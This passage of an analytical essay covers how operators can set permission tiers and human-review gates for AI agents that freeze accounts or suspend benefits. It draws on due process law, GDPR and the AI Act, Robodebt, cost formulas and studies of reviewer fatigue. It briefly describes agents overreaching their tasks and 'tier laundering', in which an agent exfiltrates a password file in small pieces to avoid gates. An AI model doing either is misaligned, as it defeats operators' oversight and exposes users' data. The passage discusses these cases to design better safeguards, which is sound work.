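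The second factor also requires an error rate, and the parties in *Mathews* gave reversal rates ranging from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent. The high figure covered only people who had pursued an appeal past the first stage. The low figure was based on all terminations and left out errors that the agency had corrected at that first stage, typically within two months. Using it means treating everyone who never appealed as correctly terminated, although some of them may have given up. An operator that judges its agent by the number of successful appeals also assumes that the agent was right about everyone who didn't appeal.

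### How far back payment repaired the harm

I think the majority in *Mathews* gave too little weight to the first factor. The government conceded that someone who appealed waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing. According to a footnote in the opinion, the families of disabled workers in 1965 had a median income of $2,836 and median liquid assets of $940, or about four months' income. Autor and colleagues have since found that longer waits for a first decision on the same benefits reduced later employment, even though successful applicants received back payments.

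Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure after the benefits stopped. Creditors had repossessed the furniture, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. The majority fitted procedures to "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A permission tier has to do the same, since it applies one rule to a whole class of actions. But this works only if somebody has measured what usually happens, and the majority offered little evidence that most families could manage for a year without benefits.

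The majority was also less confident in back payment as a remedy than its decision suggests. It accepted that Eldridge had at least a plausible claim that back payment would not repair the damage of a mistaken termination, and it used this to explain why he could sue before exhausting the agency's appeals.

Congress later gave many disability recipients what the Court had refused Eldridge, a hearing before their benefits end. A 1983 law, which Congress made permanent in 1990, lets people whose benefits are ending because their health has improved choose to keep receiving them until a judge within the agency has heard their appeal. The agency can ask for the money back if they lose, which moves some of the risk to the recipient. A cautious person with a good case may decline the payments for fear of the debt.

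### The cost to other claimants

Justice Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, knew of no other situation in which the law made someone who disputed a debt keep paying a person who could never pay the money back. He also thought the decision would hurt the poor. If officials couldn't easily remove people from the welfare rolls, he predicted, they would investigate each applicant exhaustively before adding them, which would leave some people destitute during the investigation and keep others off the rolls altogether. The majority in *Mathews* similarly reasoned that because a programme's funds are limited, the cost of protecting people who turn out to be ineligible may come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

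The best objection to requiring review before harmful actions is that it takes staff time away from other cases, and this applies to agents too. A caseworker who spends the morning reviewing proposed suspensions isn't approving new claims, and the people waiting on those claims also suffer a loss that back payments won't fully repair. An operator that counts the unrecovered losses of people whose payments it suspends has to count theirs as well.

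But the objection is much stronger against an oral hearing than against a short notice. A hearing needs an official, a room and several hours, while an agent can write a notice in seconds and sort the replies for a person to read. Most people whose circumstances really have changed may not answer, and officials in *Goldberg* argued that recipients accepted most terminations without a challenge. Black also only predicted that admissions would slow, and an operator can test this by comparing new applicants' waiting times before and after the gate starts.

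In *Goldberg* the Court acknowledged that officials may act first where delay threatens the public, as when they seize food unfit to eat. But the Constitution may still require a prompt hearing afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but found the procedure unconstitutional because, without a guarantee of a prompt hearing, he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

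The bank's freeze resembles this case more than it resembles *Goldberg*, because a thief could empty the account during a notice period. The U.S. Constitution's guarantee of due process binds governments, so it doesn't require a private bank to give the customer a hearing. The reasoning still suggests that the bank's agent should freeze the account at once and that a person should examine the customer's evidence within a day or two, since three weeks is too long for a measure justified by urgency.

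### What money can and cannot make good

Courts make a similar judgment when someone asks for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before a trial. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court restated the test. The person asking must show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable, roughly, if a court could not put it right later with money or another remedy.

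Courts don't usually treat lost income as irreparable harm. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), a government employee asked a court to block her dismissal while she appealed. The Supreme Court held that a temporary loss of pay, which she could recover if she won, was not normally irreparable, though it allowed for exceptions in extraordinary cases. A delayed benefit looks repairable by that standard. Judges are more willing to find irreparable harm when someone faces eviction, the loss of medical treatment or the disclosure of confidential information.

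Judges have disagreed about disability payments. In *Lopez v. Heckler* (1983), a federal appeals court agreed that restoring benefits later would not make up for the hardship of going without them. Justice Rehnquist then suspended the part of the order that required the government to resume payments during the appeal.

English courts ask whether damages would be an adequate remedy, and under *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975) they also consider whether the defendant could pay them. The second question matters for permission tiers because a $400 loss is repairable only if the operator pays it. The San Francisco households that reapplied for food assistance, for example, received no back payment.

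A tier designer shouldn't adopt the irreparable-harm test unchanged. Judges apply it strictly because they have heard only part of the evidence and an injunction may restrain someone who has done nothing wrong. They therefore disregard many losses that nobody will repay, such as the evenings a claimant spends on the phone. A ten-day notice restrains the operator much less than an injunction, so a smaller loss can justify it.

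### European and British rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision can be allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

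Article 22 does not distinguish between decisions the organisation can reverse and those it cannot. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 come closer to a test of whether the person can recover, because they list a prolonged or permanent impact as one sign of a significant effect. A three-week freeze on someone's wages would probably qualify. The bank might still rely on an exception, since the regulation's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise.

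The *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 prevents organisations from avoiding Article 22 by splitting a decision in two. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. By the same reasoning, an agent that only recommends a suspension may be making the decision if employees nearly always follow its recommendation.

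The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) said that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expected the European Parliament to settle its position in February. The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree.

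Britain has already moved away from a general ban on significant automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. An organisation may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most lawful grounds, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decisions it has taken and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

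An organisation can provide all of these safeguards after the decision has taken effect. A benefits office could stop a payment on Monday, send the explanation on Tuesday and offer a human review the following month. An operator can choose to give notice first, as the UK tax authority later did for child benefit, but the new articles don't generally require this.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Its list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, systems that screen job applicants, and credit scoring systems, except those used to detect financial fraud. The benefits office's agent would probably be on the list, and the bank's would probably not. Providers must design listed systems so that people can oversee them and can disregard, override or reverse their outputs. The operator must assign this oversight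 to people with the competence and authority to do it. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a listed system's output can also ask the operator to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The power to reverse an output covers only what the operator can undo, so an overseer who lifts a suspension after 45 days has used it successfully. Another part of the Act addresses reversibility for the affected person more clearly than any published tier scheme. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must consider how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed. An outcome that harms a person's health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible, even if there is a technical fix for the record. But this criterion applies to the Commission's amendments to the list and doesn't specify which of an operator's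 actions need a check beforehand.

The amending regulation that postpones these duties has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The right to an explanation depends on the same list of uses, so in practice it is probably delayed too.

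| Rule | What it looks at | When it protects the person | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant effects on the person | Before the decision, unless an exception applies; otherwise mostly after | In force; changes under negotiation |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Legal or similarly significant effects on the person | Mostly after; before for some sensitive data | In force |
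| AI Act, human oversight | Whether the system's use is high-risk | While the system is in use, so possibly before the decision | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| AI Act, explanation | Significant adverse effects on the person | After the decision | Tied to the postponed high-risk list |

None of these rules exempts an action because the operator can undo it. If an operator in Europe puts account freezes or benefit suspensions in its lowest tier for that reason, it is using a test that isn't in the law.

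### Automated administration and Robodebt

Legal scholars noticed early that procedures designed for human officials work poorly for software. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron described a Colorado benefits system in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. Nobody had voted for these rules or announced them, but the system applied them to every claimant. She argued that the *Mathews* factors undervalue safeguards when a court applies them to one person at a time. Paying an expert to examine the software seems too expensive when one claimant's benefit is at stake, although the same error may affect thousands of people. She recommended that systems record the rules behind each decision, and that officials who hear appeals explain in detail how much they relied on the computer.

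Her argument changes how the benefits office should decide whether to require a check. If its agent matches people by name alone, the same mistaken suspension can happen to anyone with a common name, so the office should weigh the burden of a check against the losses of all of them.

Calo and Citron went further in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). They argued that legislatures give agencies power because agencies are supposed to have expertise and exercise judgment. An agency that hands its decisions to software its own staff can't explain undermines that justification, and better hearings won't restore it. They wanted agencies to adopt technology where it adds to the agencies' expertise. This is a good argument about whether to automate a decision at all, but it is less help to an operator choosing between a notice and a human reviewer.

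Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how a check before the action can fail. The government compared the income that people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match, it could spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. The Australian tax year starts in July. Someone who earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost their job and claimed benefits from January to June, would therefore appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The system then calculated a debt for payments the person had been fully entitled to.

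Recipients were first sent a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. If they didn't answer, the system used the average, even though some never received the letter. This kind of check tests whether someone can reply in time and counts silence as evidence of a debt. The office in the earlier example would have the same problem if its agent suspended everyone who missed the ten-day limit without rechecking the evidence.

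Terry Carney, a law professor who heard some of the early appeals as a tribunal member, argued in *The New Digital Future for Welfare* (2018) that an average could not prove what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight. The scheme made recipients disprove debts that the law required the government to prove. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about A$721 million to some 373,000 people.

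Appeals could have exposed the problem much sooner. Carney ruled against averaging in March 2017. But as he explained in *Robo-debt Illegality* (2019), the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal to the higher level, where a ruling would have become public. People who appealed could get their own debts cancelled, but the department kept using the same method against others for more than two years.

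## How to set the tier for an action

As Robodebt's letters showed, a check before the action can still miss the mistakes that matter. To choose a better one, an operator has to know how often its agent is wrong, who bears the loss, and which gate would reveal the error. It can work through these questions in order:

1. List every action the agent can take and everyone it touches. For an account freeze, that includes the customer, anyone who shares the account, the landlord waiting for rent, and the victim of the scam if there was one. List failures to act too, such as leaving a stolen account open.
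2. Record two undo entries for each action, one for the operator and one for the affected person. Each entry covers who starts the undo, what it takes, how long it lasts and what stays lost.
3. Estimate how often the action is mistaken.
4. Compare the gates that could catch those mistakes, and choose the one that saves the most after its own costs.
5. Let the worse of the two undo entries set the tier. If the person's entry shows a severe and lasting loss, the action needs a human decision or is off limits to the agent, even if step 4 favoured a lighter gate and the operator can undo the action in a minute.
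6. Recheck the result for volume and for errors that could hit many people at once.

The bank's freeze has these two entries:

| | Bank | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the undo | An employee | The customer, after a card fails |
| What it takes | Changing the account's status | Two calls, a bill of sale and a wait for someone to read it |
| How long it lasts | Minutes | Three weeks |
| What stays lost | A little staff time | Several evenings, and the landlord's fee unless the bank refunds it |

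Parts of this procedure have precedents. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) recommends listing an agent's actions, classifying each by its stakes and reversibility, and assigning it to one of four tiers, much as Dayos did with its helpdesk tickets. The third step follows IMDA in counting likelihood as well as severity, and Bahidika and IMDA both warn about volume. The person's undo entry and the rule that the worse entry sets the tier combine the research on burden with the law on prior hearings. None of the published schemes described earlier uses them, and nobody has tested whether they reduce harm.

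Bahidika covers third parties, but its rule is too broad for this purpose. Its strictest tier bars agents from "taking actions affecting third parties without their consent" unless several people authorise them. Read literally, that would stop a bank's agent from freezing any account by itself, even briefly. The person's undo entry lets the operator distinguish a one-hour hold from a three-week freeze.

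### Gates from lightest to heaviest

The lightest option is to act and notify, where the agent acts at once and tells the affected person what it did, why, and how to object. This isn't strictly a gate, because nothing has to happen before the action takes effect, so correct actions aren't delayed. It doesn't prevent mistakes, but it can shorten them. The bank customer could have called on the first morning instead of finding out when a card failed. Bahidika's second tier also relies on notification with a right to revoke, but it notifies the agent's user, so a bank would have to notify the customer instead.

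A notice tells the affected person about an action before it takes effect and gives them time to reply. Like the benefits office's ten-day notice, it catches errors that the person can recognise, and the burden of the delay falls mostly on the operator. It misses people who have moved or are in hospital, so the agent should recheck the evidence if nobody replies. Suspected fraud leaves no time for a notice, but in other cases a notice gives the person a chance to respond before the action takes effect, which an internal review can't. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that good judgement by the official isn't enough, and that the person subject to a decision needs room to understand, question and reshape it.

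An agent can also look for a second source of evidence before it acts. A benefits agent that matched people by name could check the date of birth and national insurance number, which would catch most cases of mistaken identity without asking the claimant to do anything. A database check takes seconds, while a letter to an employer may hold up the case for weeks. The second source must be independent of the first, because if two agencies copied an address from the same register, their records will match even when the address is wrong.

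A partial or shorter measure reduces the harm from mistakes, even though it doesn't detect them. The bank could hold only the disputed transfer and leave the customer's wages available for rent, or it could freeze the whole account for 48 hours, with the freeze ending then unless an employee renews it. The customer waits less, but the bank accepts that a thief may take whatever the limited measure leaves unprotected.

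A person who reviews each action can catch mistakes that no rule anticipated. An employee might notice that the customer had just cancelled the insurance on a car, or phone to ask about the transfer. This works only if the employee has time, evidence that the agent lacked, and the authority to refuse. Review also delays everyone whose case needs the same employee, including people whose cases have nothing to do with fraud. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that the reviewer write a justification before approving or rejecting, which takes longer but makes it harder to approve without thinking.

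The most restrictive option is to keep the action away from the agent. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes a system that hides risky tools from an agent until a trusted source has authorised their use. An operator can go further and never supply the tool. This prevents every mistake the agent would have made with it, but staff then do the work and make mistakes too, and anyone who needs the action has to wait for them.

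### The break-even rule

Every gate costs something, so the operator has to decide when one is worth having. Without a gate, mistakes cost an average of *q* × (*h*ₒ + *h*ₚ) per action. Here *q* is the share of actions that are mistaken, *h*ₒ is the operator's loss from each mistake and *h*ₚ is the affected person's. (In the earlier estimate of burden, *q* stood for the chance that someone gives up.) A gate that catches a share *s* of the mistakes saves that share of the loss. In return, the operator pays *g* for each check, and every correct action incurs a cost *d* from waiting. The gate is worth having when

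*q* × *s* × (*h*ₒ + *h*ₚ) > *g* + (1 − *q*) × *d*

Suppose a bank is deciding whether an employee should check each account freeze before it takes effect. In this example, one freeze in twenty is mistaken, and the employee would catch 80 per cent of those. A mistake costs the bank £2 in staff time and the customer £400 in lost time, fees and other losses. Each check costs £3, and thieves take an average of £5 while a correct freeze waits.

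Benefit: 0.05 × 0.8 × (£2 + £400) = £16.08

Cost: £3 + 0.95 × £5 = £7.75

The bank should use the gate. If the bank leaves out the customer's loss, the calculated benefit falls to 0.05 × 0.8 × £2 = £0.08, and it would wrongly conclude that it should allow every freeze without a check.

If thieves would take an average of £20 during the wait, the cost rises to £3 + 0.95 × £20 = £22, and this version of the check is no longer worth having. The bank should then look for a faster check, such as freezing the account at once and having an employee read the file within a day. If a customer loses £30 in one day instead of £400 over three weeks, each mistake the employee catches saves £370. The benefit is 0.05 × 0.8 × £370 = £14.80, the check costs £3, and thieves gain no time.

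The cost *d* must also include losses from correct actions that the gate stops by mistake. If employees wrongly refuse one correct freeze in ten, and each refusal lets a thief take £100, that adds £10 to *d*. In the original example, the cost then rises from £7.75 to £17.25, and the gate does more harm than good.

The rule gives the same answer whoever pays for the mistakes. If the bank compensates each wrongly frozen customer with £100, *h*ₚ falls by £100 and *h*ₒ rises by £100. But more of the harm then appears in the bank's own accounts. If it compensated customers in full, even a bank that cared only about its own costs would install the gate.

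American judges have long weighed similar quantities, both in the *Mathews* factors and in the negligence test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Hand's test compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of an injury multiplied by its size.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simpler rule for AI agents. An agent should hand a decision to a human when its chance of being right falls below

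1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

If a review costs £3 and an error costs £402, the threshold is 99.3 per cent, so an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time should ask. The rule assumes that the human always gets the answer right and that waiting costs nothing. It also counts only the costs to the human who delegated the task. If that were the bank, an error would cost £2, less than the review, so the agent would never ask.

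*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for reviewers who make mistakes. An agent that is about to finish should escalate if the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of escalating divided by the loss from an error. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time should therefore never defer to a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time. The break-even rule combines these ideas and adds the affected person's loss and the cost of delay.

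### How much human reviewers catch

The bank's calculation assumed that employees catch 80 per cent of mistaken freezes, but recent experiments suggest this may be optimistic. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. The rate was 24 per cent among people who saw the user's original instructions, the exact action, and what it would do in combination with earlier steps. But this second group took a median of 33 seconds instead of 16, and refused 14 per cent of the legitimate requests instead of 8.

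Most of that improvement came from giving people the facts. A plain log of the same facts in time order cut unsafe approvals to 33 per cent, and the further drop to 24 per cent could be due to chance.

Asking people to approve every action doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those asked about every action approved 40 per cent of these seven. Some approvals were probably deliberate, since nearly everyone was happy for the agent to phone the airport about a flight. Excluding the phone call, they still approved 32 per cent, and some let the agent read their private messages.

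Another group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance, which mostly told the agent to ask for approval. This group saw fewer prompts overall but still approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. The groups saw different selections of actions, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that fewer prompts made people more careful.

Software developers approve even more often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, though most are probably for safe commands. In an Anthropic test reported by the website Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The rate fell from roughly 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so the same people may read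 a plan carefully and then approve its steps with little scrutiny.

Habit only partly explains why users keep approving an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports, actions went through with automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, such as a command without its effect on the user's files.

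If the bank's employees performed like the people in these experiments, the value of its gate would vary widely. The check and the wait still cost £7.75 per freeze, so the gate must catch at least 39 per cent of mistakes to pay for itself.

| Reviewers | Share of bad actions caught | Benefit per freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect shown | 76% | £15.24 |
| Yan, asked about every action | 60% | £11.99 |
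| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45% | £9.05 |
| Anthropic's test, reported by Hyrax | 14% | £2.73 |
| The same test after 50 or more prompts | 5% | About £1 |

The bank can't just pick a row, because none of these people were reviewing account freezes. Volunteers who know that an experiment contains unsafe requests may be more alert than an employee who sees one mistaken freeze in twenty, but employees may have more skill and more reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The four studies that found no such bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while several of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the answer.

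An automated check did much better in Anthropic's test, catching 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. But dangerous commands often look dangerous, and no one can tell a mistaken freeze from a correct one until they find out about the car. A bank would therefore gain little from a second model that read the same file, and would do better to give an employee the customer's explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether an action is recoverable. At the bank, the prompt should show the employee the customer's three weeks as well as the minutes the operator needs to undo the freeze.

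### People whom a gate delays or leaves unprotected

Some approval checks harm the people they are supposed to protect. Suppose an agent handles applications for £200 emergency grants, and an office considers having an employee check every payment. If one payment in twenty is mistaken, the office can't recover the money, and the employee catches 80 per cent of mistakes, the check saves an average of £8 per payment. But suppose each check costs £3 and takes two days, and going without food and heating for that long harms an eligible applicant by the equivalent of £15. Because 95 per cent of payments go to eligible applicants, the average cost is £3 + 0.95 × £15 = £17.25 per payment. This exceeds the £8 saving, so the office should pay at once.

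A refusal from the same agent should have a gate. If one refusal in ten is mistaken and each mistake costs the applicant £600, an employee who catches 80 per cent of the mistakes saves applicants an average of £48 per refusal. A two-day wait costs an ineligible applicant perhaps £1, which brings the gate's total cost to about £4. An operator that protected only its own money would gate approvals instead of refusals.

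An agent can also harm a customer by failing to act. If it doesn't freeze an account when it should, the customer may lose savings that the bank never recovers. A rule that counted only the harm from mistaken freezes would lead the bank to freeze no accounts, so failures to act belong in the list made in the first step, each with its own undo entry. They are harder to review because nothing prompts anyone to look. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. An employee who sees every proposed freeze may become very good at spotting innocent customers but learn nothing about the thefts the agent missed, so the bank also has to review a sample of the accounts it left open.

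The operator should decide in advance what happens if a reviewer doesn't answer in time, choosing the default that avoids the error with more lasting damage. A temporary freeze over a suspected theft can go ahead, but if the proposed action is to suspend a benefit, the payment should continue.

### Working with uncertain estimates

Operators will rarely know these quantities precisely, and the agent's own confidence is a poor guide to *q*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. One model's estimates averaged 80 per cent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 per cent, but only because large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

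Published test scores are also a weak basis for setting a tier. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, by Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, examined 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all its criteria for public-sector use, which included realistic tasks and reporting of both cost and fairness.

The operator therefore has to check a random sample of its own agent's actions. If a bank investigates 400 freezes and finds 20 mistakes, the true rate is probably between 3 and 8 per cent. Even that wide range may be enough to make the decision because, with the other figures unchanged, the bank's gate is worth its cost whenever more than about 2.4 per cent of freezes are mistaken. Similarly, if only the customer's loss changes, the gate is worth its cost when that loss is above £192, which is less than half the original estimate.

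Each threshold assumes that only one figure changes, but several moderate errors together can reverse the result. If 3 per cent of freezes are mistaken, employees catch half of the mistakes and each mistake costs the customer £250, the benefit is only £3.78 and the cost is £7.85. The bank should then measure the most doubtful figure, perhaps by running the gate on half the cases for a month.

Iyer and Suresh Babu propose that a tool on the border between two risk levels be assigned the higher one. They reason that too high a label only adds a request for authorisation, while too low a label can expose a dangerous tool. This makes sense for a personal assistant whose user can answer immediately. But at the grants office, the higher label would leave hungry people waiting, so when unsure, the operator should choose the level that would be easier for the affected person to recover from if it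 proved wrong.

### Volume and errors with a common cause

A gate that works for one action may fail for thousands. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises operators to convert error and flag rates into the number of cases people will have to handle. If a bank freezes 600 accounts a week and each review takes ten minutes, reviewers need 100 hours a week. At the rates in the example, 30 of those freezes are mistaken and reviewers catch 24. If the bank has one reviewer instead of three, either the queue grows or the reviewer starts to skim.

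*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates 125 actions by a coding agent and a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending every action to the reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64 per cent of the actions reduced that to 42 per cent, because the reviewer was less tired. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue, so a bank can't use the simulation to work out how many freezes an employee can review well. For fraud, where the truth usually emerges, Turan recommends comparing the judgments of both the human and the automated guard with what turned out to be true, and using the better predictor.

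Low-risk actions can also add up to a high-risk one. Bahidika calls this "tier laundering" and gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords and then sends it out in 25 small pieces, none of which triggers a gate. In a scenario from Hossain and colleagues, a user lets an agent send summary totals to an auditor, and the agent then asks to send the auditor a report that it has filled with the raw invoices. Bahidika proposes keeping a running count of sensitive reads and outside contacts and raising the tier when the count passes a limit, but hasn't tested the method. A simpler safeguard is an action budget, which makes the agent stop and seek new authorisation after a set number of changes.

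Some errors spread, such as a wrong address that an agent copies to three agencies. This can justify reviewing actions even when each review, considered alone, costs more than the harm it would prevent. In a model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the expected harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it. Under the model's assumptions, the operator should review nothing if errors don't spread, but about a fifth of actions if one unreviewed error leads to others.

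Errors with a common cause are more numerous and also do more harm to each person affected. If a bank's staff can correct 100 mistaken freezes a week, and a faulty update freezes the accounts of 2,000 innocent customers on the same day, the last customer waits 20 weeks. The loss per person, *h*ₚ, is therefore much higher than the bank would estimate from isolated mistakes.

Adding more agents doesn't protect against this if they share a weakness. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reports a simulation of the reserve that a fleet of 256 agents needs against rare but recoverable losses. The reserve was $153 per agent when the agents failed independently and $782 when they were built on the same model. An agent that checks another agent's work may also repeat its errors if both use the same model. The bank can apply a new rule to 50 accounts before applying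 it to everyone, and make the agent stop if the number of freezes in a day is far above normal.

### Fixed limits for severe harms

The break-even rule uses average losses, which can obscure much larger losses to a few people. A mean loss of £400 could come from 95 customers who lose £100 each and five who lose £6,100 each. The rule can also permit severe harm to a few people if the total savings are large enough. If skipping a £3 check on 100,000 actions saves £300,000, and the only result is that one family loses a home, then under the rule the operator should skip the check unless somebody values the home at more than £300,000.

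One response is to assign a larger penalty to such losses. Nagaraj and Lee object that a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty, so a penalty can't set a limit meant to be absolute. They distinguish harms that are "not for sale" from harms that are merely "very expensive", and argue that an operator should make actions that cause the first kind impossible.

A theorem supports this. Suppose a firm sets a limit of $2,500 on its average loss in the worst 1 per cent of an agent's runs, and one run in 1,000 includes an irreversible transfer that costs at least $50,000. Even if the firm eliminates every other loss, the average over the worst 1 per cent is at least $50,000 × 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or $5,000. The firm can't meet its limit through detection and recovery alone, so it has to prevent at least some of the transfers.

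The conclusion is hard to dispute for controls that work after the action, because detecting an irreversible loss doesn't reverse it. The theorem also assumes that review can't stop the transfer. That may be true of an agent that acts in milliseconds, but a reviewer who must approve each transfer can stop some of them. In a separate simulation, Nagaraj and Lee let reviewers do this, and about 660 catastrophic transfers a year still got through in a million runs. Their figures are illustrative, but they show how a small failure rate can still produce many failures at high volume.

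Defenders of cost-benefit reasoning can reasonably reply that staff time is limited, and the hours an office spends preventing one eviction might have prevented three others. An office that refuses to put a value on a home still chooses which evictions to prevent, and may do so without noticing. Customers might also accept a tiny risk of a disastrous freeze in return for better protection against theft, if everyone faces the same risk.

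The people affected usually don't face the same risk. People with common names or irregular incomes are more likely to trigger a mistaken match, and people without savings are more likely to lose their homes as a result. They would bear the harm of protecting everyone else. The argument about evictions is stronger because it weighs severe harms against each other, but it doesn't justify trading a family's home for the convenience of thousands of customers or a saving in staff time.

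An operator can accept both points by setting a minimum gate for a short list of severe harms and using the break-even rule for everything else. The list might include losing a home, going without essential medicine, and having an address disclosed to a violent former partner. The EU's AI Act similarly singles out harms to health, safety and fundamental rights. If an action could plausibly cause a listed harm, either a person must decide each case or the agent must not act. The break-even rule can justify a stricter gate for these actions, but not a looser one.

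The list has to stay short because almost any action could, with enough bad luck, contribute to an eviction. An operator that required review for every such action would overload its reviewers and delay the people most in need. A fixed minimum also can't settle a case where either choice could cause severe harm. For example, freezing an account may protect someone's life savings or stop them buying insulin. In that case, the bank should hold the suspicious transfer, leave enough money for the pharmacy, and have someone call the customer the same day.

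## A worked case: the UK child benefit suspensions of 2025

In autumn 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped Child Benefit payments to 23,794 people because travel records suggested they had left the country. Most of them were still entitled to the money. No AI agent was involved, and HMRC says its staff made each suspension by hand. The case is still a good test of the procedure for setting tiers, because HMRC acted on a match between two databases and could later restart and backdate the payments. A scheme based only on whether the operator could undo the action would have allowed these suspensions without a check.

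The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit. A family can claim for a newborn and hear nothing more from HMRC until the child turns 16, so payments to people who emigrate may continue for years. HMRC estimated that fraud and error in the benefit cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2 per cent of spending, and unreported moves abroad were among the main causes.

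### From pilot to rollout

In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders, which returned 4,262 whose flight records suggested an absence of at least 12 weeks. Airlines submit most of the data in these records before departure, so the records include people who booked a flight but never boarded it. The Home Office warned HMRC that a match could start an enquiry but couldn't settle where somebody lived.

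Before contacting anyone, experienced staff searched payroll tax records for signs that each claimant was still working in the UK. This check removed 527 people, and a few simpler checks removed 79. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them for evidence of residence. It found 61 per cent of them ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and took the high rate as support for suspending first. But the pilot also stopped payments to 1,411 people who turned out to be eligible.

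Before the full rollout began in August 2025, HMRC moved the employment check to the end of the enquiry, when payments had already stopped. It did this because the experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.

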